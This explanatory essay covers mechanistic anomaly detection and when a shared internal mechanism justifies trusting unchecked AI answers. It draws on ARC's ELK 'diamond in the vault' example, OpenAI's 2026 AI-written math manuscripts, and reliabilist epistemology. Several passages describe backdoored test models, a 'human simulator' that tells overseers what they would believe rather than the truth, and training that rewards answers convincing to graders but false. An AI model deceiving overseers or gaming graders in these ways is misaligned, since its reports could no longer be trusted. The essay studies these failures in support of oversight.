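# Mechanistic anomaly detection and shared mechanisms as evidence for unchecked AI answers

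## What is an unchecked answer, and why look inside the model?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a family of methods for flagging when a neural network produces an output by a different internal process from the one behind a set of trusted outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend, introduced the idea. One hope is that MAD could vet answers nobody can verify directly. An answer is *checked* if someone has verified it independently of the model that gave it, and *unchecked* otherwise, including when nobody can verify it. People mostly want a capable model for questions they cannot already answer, so much of its usefulness depends on unchecked answers.

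### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

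A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error broke the central argument of one withdrawn paper and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from a cluster of papers without Lean proofs, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Accounts differ on who found the error after publication. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

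Estimates of how much of the collection is unchecked vary. According to the repository's notes, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), roughly 42% of top-line results have a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports Lean versions for 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%). Fakti reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that about half of the results were released without full verification. The counts may use different units, and OpenAI has said that it will keep adding formalisations. By any of these counts, about half the results or more had not been fully checked when they appeared.

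Lean has verified 42% of the results, but this doesn't show that the others are probably correct, because the verified results are not a random sample. A false theorem, correctly stated, cannot be proved in Lean, so it stays unformalised however long anyone works on it. The formalised results would therefore look just as good whether the model's raw error rate were 2% or 40%. The share of attempted formalisations that failed because the proof was wrong would be more informative. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are a poor substitute, because they include only problems that somebody found within a day or so, and some of the repairs were as minor as an outdated citation. OpenAI has also released no data on which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable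 and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His estimate is an informed guess, but nobody has a much better one at present.

Even a checked answer can be wrong in ways the check didn't cover. Lean verifies that a formal statement follows, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original theorem or that the written proof is sound. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits later found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false.

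OpenAI's best-known proof had a related problem. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a paper and a Lean version together. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the paper, so it doesn't guarantee that the paper's proof is correct. At least one estimate in the paper is stronger than anything the code proves. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, both proofs reach the same conclusion, but the computer has verified only the one in Lean.

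### Why a good record need not carry over

Suppose a model answers 100 checked questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so we can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%. But this calculation assumes that the next question comes from the same population as the first 100. Unchecked questions usually come from a different population, and they have often gone unchecked because they are hard.

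Research-level mathematics gives some idea of the gap. First Proof is a challenge made up of unpublished problems that the specialists who posed them had already solved. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Experts then judged at least five attempts likely to be correct and rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. On the second batch, in June, the best model got six or seven out of ten basically right, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The model behind the October manuscripts is probably much stronger, so these scores are out of date. The rejected proof is the more lasting lesson, because it shows that a developer can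 be confident in a wrong proof.

The hardest questions can get the least checking. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework underneath much of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that the physicists have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

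Graders can also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify caught a major error in a proof drafted by GPT-6 Pro, which then repaired it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then caught a second error that broke the proof. Approval from several AI reviewers is therefore not enough to count an answer as checked, especially if they tend to miss the same errors as the author. Checking is also hard for human referees. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language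 models, observes that most model-written mathematics comes with no way to check it and that its faults are getting harder to spot from a surface reading. A typical fault is applying a lemma where its conditions don't hold.

The problem gets worse if developers train a model on graders' approval, because training then favours whatever convinces the grader. Where the grader is reliable, the convincing answers are the true ones, so the model's record looks excellent. But a convincing answer can be false on questions where the grader can go wrong, and nobody is in a position to notice those errors.

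### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the standard version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for ARC. The problem, usually called ELK, is how to get a model to report facts that it represents internally but that people cannot check.

In their example, an owner keeps a diamond in a vault and points cameras at it. A machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to use its forecasts to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The cameras will show a diamond if it is there, but also if a thief has put a picture in front of the lens or left a fake on the plinth, so the owner can't tell from the footage alone whether the diamond is still there. A model that forecasts the footage well in both cases presumably represents, somewhere in its computation, which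 one will happen.

Training the model to answer "is the diamond still there?" on cases where people know the truth doesn't ensure that it will answer truthfully on other cases, because two different procedures would answer every training case correctly. The *direct translator* reads the answer off the model's internal representation of the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as the answer. The two agree on every checked case but disagree when something has fooled the cameras, and if the people who label the training examples rely on the same cameras, more examples won't separate them.

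ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, suggests a way around this. The first step is to find out why the model forecasts a steady image of a diamond on a *trusted set* of situations, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The second is to check whether the image appears in a new forecast for the same reason. The normal reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond well. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the normal reason. Atoms ordinarily stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here a very large disturbance has been engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged.

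This idea is appealing, but it requires defining what counts as "the reason" for a network's output and then finding that reason in a network with billions of parameters. ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation and that finding the explanations might be impossible.

The example also separates MAD from ordinary outlier detection. Smoke in the vault would be an *unusual input*, unlike anything in the trusted set, yet the model might process it in the usual way and forecast correctly. A forecast of an empty plinth would be an *unusual output*, which anyone could see was bad news. With the replica, the input and output can both look ordinary while the *cause* of the output has changed. ARC gives more everyday examples for language models. Asked whether at least one of two claims is true, a model may answer "yes" because it represents the first claim as true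 or because it represents the second as true. A detector that looks only at inputs and outputs cannot detect this difference. The computation between them does differ, and we can record all of it in a neural network, unlike in a human expert.

The problem is most pressing for systems that only answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could serve as a guardrail by estimating whether another system's proposed action would cause harm. Testing such an estimate by letting the action go ahead could cause the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. Users would have one less reason to distrust a predictor without goals, but they would still need grounds for believing the answers they cannot test.

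### What there is to look at

As a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called *activations*, which change with every input. The *weights*, which determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's, are fixed once training ends. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that tends to represent one recognisable property, such as the text being in French. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. *Mechanism* is a looser term for the part of the computation that produces a given output, and researchers disagree about how finely to divide a computation into mechanisms.

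A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand statements known to be true or false, records the activations, and fits coefficients so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for true statements and low for false ones. The same sum gives a score for any new statement. Probes take little compute, but they have the same ambiguity as the vault example. A probe fitted only to checked statements may track either truth or what a well-informed person would believe.

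To test a detector, researchers need cases where they know that the mechanism differed. They can create such cases with a *backdoor*, by training a model to behave normally except when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. They then know which outputs the trigger caused. ARC recommends this as one of the cleanest test problems because any useful MAD method should pass it, but concedes that a planted trigger is much more artificial than the difference between a diamond and a doctored camera. The detector is also given the triggered input, which makes its task much easier than finding a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

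Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random anomalous case than to a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Take five forecasts from the vault, where a higher score means more suspicious:

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
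| A | Diamond present | 0.1 |
| B | Diamond present | 0.3 |
| C | Diamond present | 0.6 |
| D | Camera tampered with | 0.5 |
| E | Fake diamond | 0.9 |

Two anomalous cases and three normal ones make six pairs. E outscores all three normal cases. D outscores A and B but loses to C. The detector gets five pairs out of six right, for an AUROC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

To use the detector, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. A threshold of 0.4 flags C, D and E. The *miss rate*, the share of anomalous cases it accepts, is then zero, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of normal cases it flags, is one third. A threshold of 0.7 flags only E, which lowers the false alarm rate to zero but raises the miss rate to one half.

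The AUROC averages over all such choices, which can be misleading for unchecked answers. If a detector ranks 95 of 100 anomalous answers above every normal answer and the other five below every normal answer, its AUROC is high, at 0.95. But any threshold that accepts even one normal answer also accepts those five anomalous answers.

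## When does a shared mechanism justify trusting an unchecked answer?

The argument for trusting an unchecked answer because of how the model produced it has three premises:

1. The mechanism was right on the trusted set.
2. The new answer came from the same mechanism.
3. The mechanism is as reliable on the new question as it was on the trusted set.

If all of them hold, the new answer is about as likely to be right as an answer in the trusted set. A mechanism can be right on one set of questions and wrong on another, so besides a good record and a matching mechanism, this conclusion needs separate support for the claim that the mechanism's reliability carries over to the new question.

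Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a similar theory called *process reliabilism*. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who glimpses it briefly from a great distance, because brief and distant glimpses lead to more mistakes. The theory doesn't require believers to be able to defend their beliefs, or even to know that the process behind them is reliable, which makes it attractive for computations that nobody can follow step by step. But a person deciding whether to act on an unchecked answer also needs some evidence that the process is reliable.

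### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

A record of right answers shows that a mechanism works on the questions people asked, but not that it is the mechanism they wanted. Suppose the human simulator from the vault example produced the trusted set. If the model then said that a fake diamond was real, a perfect detector would correctly find the same mechanism at work, and the owner would accept a false answer. So the answers in the trusted set have to be correct and also come from the mechanism people wanted.

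Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that had a good record but whose conclusions were still unjustified. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained the network on more than 1,850 ID photos to separate people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. To check that it had not memorised the photos, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. Durán argues that these results don't justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. He adds that tracing how the network reached its output wouldn't help, because the functions that produced an output can't also be the grounds for believing it. An anomaly detector wouldn't justify the belief either, since the network might process a new photo exactly as it processed the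 old ones.

Whether the new answer came from the same mechanism is an empirical question, and existing detectors often get it wrong. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that no detector worked across all the models and tasks they tried. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a search for training strategies that assume only that tampering is conceptually distinct from the normal mechanism behind the model's predictions. Even if the two mechanisms are always distinct, there may be no efficient way to tell them apart.

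### The same routine on longer numbers

Reliability may not carry over even when the mechanism stays the same. For example, a routine can add two whole numbers by computing all the columns at once, instead of working from right to left and passing each carry along. To decide whether a carry arrives in a column, this routine uses only the three columns immediately to the right.

The routine is always correct for numbers of up to three digits, because no carry has to travel more than three columns. For example, it adds 999 and 1 and gets 1,000. But in 9,999 + 1, the carry from the units column has to travel four columns to reach the front. The routine computes the front digit from only the tens, hundreds and thousands columns, which add up to 999 and produce no carry on their own, so it leaves out the leading 1. The other columns are all zeros, so its answer is 0.

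Most long sums are easier for the routine than this one. A column passes a carry along only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten if the digits are random. The routine goes wrong when there are three such columns in a row and a carry enters from the right. For each column that can fail, the chance of this is about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2, or one in 2,000. Allowing for errors that fall next to each other, the routine gets about 1% of sums wrong when the numbers have 25 digits, and about 10% when they have 240. No number of tests on three-digit numbers would reveal an error.

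The routine takes the same steps throughout, so a perfect detector would accept all of its answers. The mechanism was right on the trusted set, but Lyons points out in *Algorithm and Parameters* that a single algorithm can be highly reliable on one range of inputs and unreliable on another.

A mechanism that was reliable on checked answers can also fail on an unchecked one because its inputs are false. Goldman recognized that good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so he required reasoning only to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true, and separately required the inputs to be justified. For example, a model writing a proof might apply a valid step to a lemma it has misremembered. A detector that compared only the step would find nothing unusual, so it would also have to cover the recall of the lemma.

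Finally, the mechanism can stay the same while the world around it changes. Goldman considered judging a process only by how often it leads to true beliefs in surroundings that nobody has manipulated. He did so because of a case in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. The vault's owner can't use this restriction, because he is worried about manipulation.

### How many accepted answers would be wrong?

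Suppose a detector accepts some answers and flags the rest, and the user relies only on those it accepts. How often the user is misled depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the share of all answers that come from some other mechanism;
- *m*, the detector's miss rate on those answers;
- *a*, its false alarm rate on answers from the vetted mechanism;
- *d*, the error rate of the other mechanism;
- *s*, the error rate of the vetted mechanism on the new questions.

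Answers that come from another mechanism and still get through make up a share *q·m* of the total, and a fraction *d* of them are wrong. Answers that come from the vetted mechanism and get through make up (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), and a fraction *s* of them are wrong. Dividing the wrong accepted answers by all accepted answers gives

error rate among accepted answers = [*q·m·d* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)·*s*] / [*q·m* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)].

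For example, let *q* = 0.05, *m* = 0.05, *a* = 0.37 and *d* = 0.5, and consider 10,000 answers. Another mechanism produced 500 of them. The detector accepts 25 of these, and about 12 or 13 are wrong. The vetted mechanism produced the other 9,500, and the detector accepts 5,985. If *s* is 1%, about 60 of those are wrong, so about 72 of the 6,010 accepted answers are wrong, or 1.2%. If *s* is 10%, nearly 600 of the vetted mechanism's accepted answers are wrong, and the error rate among all accepted answers is 10.2%.

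| What the user accepts | Error rate if *s* = 1% | Error rate if *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| Answers that pass this detector | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Answers that pass a perfect detector | 1.0% | 10.0% |

In the middle column, the detector removes most of the avoidable errors, but it also discards 37% of the answers from the vetted mechanism. In the right-hand column it makes little difference, and even a perfect detector wouldn't help much. A detector that looks only for a change of mechanism can't push the error rate below *s*, because errors by the vetted mechanism don't count as anomalies.

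These figures are sensitive to *q*, which may be much higher on hard questions if a model that cannot solve a problem in the usual way resorts to something else. With *q* at 0.5 and *s* at 1%, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 1.2% to 4.6%. The formula also assumes that the answers a detector misses are typical of the other mechanism, which may not be true. If a detector misses mainly the best imitations, *d* should be higher for those than for the rest. With *q* at 0.5 and every missed answer wrong, the error rate reaches 8.3%.

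An error rate of 1.2% describes the accepted answers as a group. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can still fail to give its user knowledge, and compares the case with beliefs that rest on bare statistics. For example, the owner of a lottery ticket can be almost certain that it will lose, but most philosophers would deny that she knows this before the draw. A low error rate is enough for someone choosing which of a thousand proofs to read first, but someone building on one theorem for years might want to know more about that theorem.

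### Where an estimate of the error rate could come from

Since *s* sets the floor, the user needs some idea of what it is. The obvious way to estimate it is to count. By the calculation used earlier for 100 checked questions, 300 correct answers without a mistake put the rate below 1% with about 95% confidence, since 0.99^300 is about 4.9%. (In general, *n* correct checks and no errors give a bound of roughly 3/*n*.)

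But that bound holds only for questions like the 300. Three hundred correct sums of three-digit numbers are evidence that the adding routine rarely fails on three-digit numbers, but they are no evidence about 240-digit numbers. Three thousand correct sums would lower the bound to 0.1%, still only for three-digit numbers. If half of the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones and have a 1% error rate, while the mechanism gets 19% of the other half wrong, the overall error rate is 10%. Goldman likewise argues that a belief about a population is better justified if it rests on random or varied instances than on a narrow sector. But nobody can draw a random sample of questions and check all of them if some can't be checked.

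Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, tried to find other grounds for reliance. They were writing about computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for a person to inspect, and they adapted process reliabilism into what they call *computational reliabilism*. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, and four things can show that it is:

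- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the real system;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether differently constructed models give the same result;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no way to measure how much each adds. They also want researchers to show that these sources are themselves reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

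These sources give only limited help with unchecked answers. Verification compares a program with the mathematical model it is meant to implement. It would catch the fault in the adding routine at once, since anyone who read the program would see the three-column limit, but most of what a trained network does has no such model to compare it with. Robustness analysis would mean asking several models and trusting them where they agree, but agreement counts for less if the models share blind spots, as when three AI reviews all passed a proof that contained a fatal error. A history of successes is again subject to the sampling problem. Validation includes extrapolating from the tested conditions to the intended ones, which is the step in doubt.

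Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal. Their example of a justified belief, that 2 + 2 = 4, also comes with a condition, which is that the arithmetic stays within a limited set of operations. Durán has since extended the view to machine learning, and says that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, not just a track record. This seems to be the right concept for unchecked answers, because we need to know how the mechanism would do on questions that nobody has checked. But a propensity is harder to measure than a track record, because it has to be inferred.

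Durán presents two rival ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output: inspecting the algorithm's inner workings, and establishing from outside that it is reliable. The shared-mechanism argument uses both. We inspect the inner workings to decide which group of answers a new answer belongs to, and then rely on that group's track record. A model might have an error rate of 1% when it derives an answer and 30% when it recalls one imperfectly, and a user who could tell these cases apart would know much more than one who had only the average. Durán's objection that an output's own causes can't justify it therefore does not refute the argument, because the justification comes from other answers with the same kind of cause. Whether this works depends on what counts as the same kind of cause.

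### How finely to divide mechanisms

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so in one sense all of its answers come from the same mechanism. Under that definition, the second premise is always true and the argument reduces to "this model has usually been right". Requiring identical processing would make the premise always false, because no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, and a detector would flag everything. A useful definition has to fall between these extremes, and choosing one is the problem of *grain*.

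Answers that share a narrowly defined mechanism are more alike, so it is more plausible that reliability carries over from one to another. But each mechanism then has fewer checked answers. Suppose the 300 correct answers come from ten mechanisms, with 30 answers each. The 30 correct answers from any one mechanism bound its error rate at about 9.5%, compared with 1% for the whole set.

We can describe the adding routine as "adding", which it sometimes gets wrong, or as "adding numbers when no carry travels more than three columns", which it always gets right. A detector that used the narrower description would flag 9,999 + 1 and accept 1,234 + 4,321, and every answer it accepted would be right. But we could write that description only because we already knew where the routine fails.

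Goldman saw the same difficulty in his own theory. A process has a success rate only as a general type, and every particular event belongs to many types. A type so narrow that it occurs only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) develops this into a full objection. In its example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that led to her belief is an instance of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. It is also an instance of identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails, though here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Under reliabilism, her belief is justified if the process is reliable, but the theory gives no rule for choosing which of these types to measure.

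Conee and Feldman require any solution to be principled, which rules out choosing a type case by case to fit beliefs we already consider justified. They compare this to explaining that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then working out what is suitable by looking at the winners. Researchers who build detectors could make a similar mistake by adjusting the grain until the detector flags the wrong answers in a set of checked questions. The adjustment may reflect only where the errors in that set happened to be.

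Choosing the narrowest possible type does not work, especially in mathematics. A type that includes every causal detail of how a belief arose can lead only to that one belief. If the belief is mathematical, the type is always right or always wrong, depending on whether the belief is true, so nobody could find out whether the mechanism was reliable without first finding out whether the answer was true. Very narrow types can also make bad methods count as reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that exact appearance, a type that includes the appearance never produces an error, and Jones counts as no less justified than Smith, who knows what an elm looks like.

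A related question is what counts as the relevant mechanism. When someone judges what they see using only the distinction between black and white, the mechanism could be the whole visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or just the part active at the time. For a neural network, the corresponding options would be the whole network, a circuit, or the particular features active on one input.

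Conee and Feldman considered the problem insoluble and process reliabilism hopeless. Philosophers have replied in several ways, some of them more useful for neural networks than others:

- William Alston suggested that only one type is psychologically real for each belief. Conee and Feldman answer that several are. Smith's response to a leaf shape is part of a disposition to recognise maples, and also part of a broader disposition to sort trees by species.
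- Mark Heller held that context picks out the type. This works when a speaker has just listed three ways to start an old car, but people who say that Smith knows there is a maple nearby seldom have any particular process in mind. The developers of a detector could fix the context deliberately, by listing the distinctions that matter to them, though only for the kinds of mechanism that they had thought of.
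- Juan Comesaña proposed that the type is believing a given thing on the basis of given evidence. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. For present purposes it also has the drawback, which Lyons points out, of ignoring how the system gets from the evidence to the belief.

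Michael Bishop, in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (2010), argues that the generality problem arises whenever someone reasons that a belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, whatever theory of justification they hold. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this and maintains that reliabilism has its own version of the problem. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) sides with reliabilists who answer the objection without offering a theory of which type is relevant. That may be good enough in a debate between theories, but it doesn't help anyone building a detector, which must use some grain. Bishop's point also applies to the shared-mechanism argument, which reasons from the reliability of a process to the credibility of its output, so its supporters can't escape the problem by rejecting reliabilism.

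Lyons gives the most promising reply for this purpose. He defines a process by its *algorithm*, the step-by-step procedure that takes inputs to outputs, together with its *parameters*, general conditions that systematically affect how the procedure runs, such as lighting or drunkenness. A large lookup table, repeated addition, and the multiplication method taught at school are different algorithms, even though they can all give the same products. To stop people from splitting an algorithm indefinitely, into one for recognising dogs and another for recognising cats, Lyons asks whether damage could remove one ability and leave the other. If it couldn't, the two abilities count as sharing one algorithm. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by disabling parts of it and observing which abilities disappear together.

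Lyons can leave it to cognitive psychology to say which algorithms people use and which conditions affect them, but there is no agreed science of this kind yet for large neural networks. Lyons also sets aside the separate question of which environment to measure a process's reliability in. A process might give mostly true beliefs next to some rocks and fail a few feet away. A complete answer to the problem of grain would therefore tell us which past answers came from the same mechanism as the new one, but might not tell us whether that mechanism is reliable on the new question.

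We can settle that question for the adding routine because we know why it gets short sums right. Three columns are enough to account for every carry. We can see that this reason doesn't apply to 9,999 + 1 without checking any four-digit sums. We can also use it to identify the right grain, since it implies that the distance a carry travels matters and the day of the week doesn't. ARC's plan for the vault would give us the same kind of knowledge about a network that nobody wrote by hand, but researchers would need a way to state such reasons precisely enough for a computer to find and test them.

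## What is a heuristic explanation of a network's behaviour, and can one be found?

The reason the adding routine gets short sums right is simple enough to turn into a proof, but we probably can't prove that a large neural network behaves well. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to put a worst-case limit on every interaction between parts of the network, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being proved. These limits add up until the guarantee is too loose to use.

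It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. Almost everyone expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0s, because the digits show no pattern, but nobody has proved it. ARC therefore proposes assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and working out the best guess that follows. It calls the result a *heuristic explanation*. Finding more structure can overturn it, so our confidence in it depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for more.

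### The presumption of independence

The default guess comes from a rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. Write E[X] for the average value of X. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

and revise the estimate if we later find a connection.

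Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their product is 1 only when both are 1, so the default estimate of its average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we then find that Y always equals X, the product equals X, and the estimate rises to 0.5. If we find instead that Y is always the opposite of X, the estimate falls to 0. Until we know something about how X and Y are related, we have no reason to move the estimate either way.

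Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be roughly N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. But the two events are connected. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but together the known corrections raise it by about 30%. Although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, the argument gives a good reason to expect it.

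The same argument can fail badly. Applied to pairs that differ by 1, it also predicts infinitely many, with probability 1, until we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability from a heuristic argument accounts only for chance, given the structure we know about, and not for the possibility that we have overlooked something, which is usually the bigger worry for someone relying on an unchecked answer.

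Christiano and colleagues wanted to make this reasoning precise enough for a computer. They define a *heuristic estimator* as a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For instance, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the terms, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its guess. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

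Valid arguments could mislead even a perfect estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so that the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them, so the source of the arguments matters a great deal.

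### Following averages and correlations through a network

Treating the neurons in a network as independent is a poor assumption, because many of them read the same inputs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a small logic circuit that has three random input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each of those gates outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the two gates share an input and usually give the same output, so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%.

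One remedy is to track correlations as well as averages. The *covariance* of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the error in E[XY] from presuming independence. For the two equal bits it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. In *covariance propagation*, we describe each layer's activations by their averages and covariances, assume they follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and calculate the next layer's averages and covariances.

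Here is a tiny network in which this makes a difference. The input is a random number from the standard Gaussian distribution, with average 0 and variance 1. Two neurons each apply the ReLU function to it, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. A third neuron subtracts one result from the other and applies ReLU again. Since the first two neurons always agree, the output is always 0. Without running the network, we can estimate its average output as follows:

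1. The output of each of the first two neurons has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
2. If we presume that the two are independent, their difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Treating the difference as Gaussian, we predict an average output of 0.329, which is wrong.
3. If we also track their covariance, which is 0.341, the variance of the difference is 0.682 − 2 × 0.341 = 0. We predict an output of 0, which is right.

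Covariances are not always enough. Applying ReLU a second time to the output of one of those neurons changes nothing, because the output is never negative, so the average stays at 0.399. But covariance propagation treats the output as Gaussian, and a Gaussian with the same average and variance is below zero about a quarter of the time. Its estimate of the average is therefore too high, at 0.485.

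To do better, we need *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with averages (first order) and covariances (second order). Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. They can also capture dependencies among variables that are absent from every pair. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three are independent, so from the pairs alone we would estimate that all three are 1 with probability 1/8. This never happens, and the third-order cumulant is −1/8.

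Christiano and colleagues proposed *cumulant propagation* in 2022 but considered it inadequate as a general estimator, partly because it often gave impossible values, such as probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made a version work for one kind of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network that alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. Given the weights of a particular MLP, their algorithm estimates its average output over random Gaussian inputs:

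1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones. This step introduces no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU, it approximates the function by a series of polynomials, cuts the series short, and uses the result to estimate the cumulants of the output.
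4. It keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order K, goes on to the next layer, and at the end reads off the average.

The shortened series works well for the covariance of two different neurons, which is small in a wide network. It works badly for the covariance of a neuron with itself, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm handles repeated neurons separately. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and one other, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method lost its advantage.

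### Scoring an explanation

Most behaviours have many possible explanations, and ARC needs a way to compare them. It proposes *surprise accounting*, which adds up how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) of them, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

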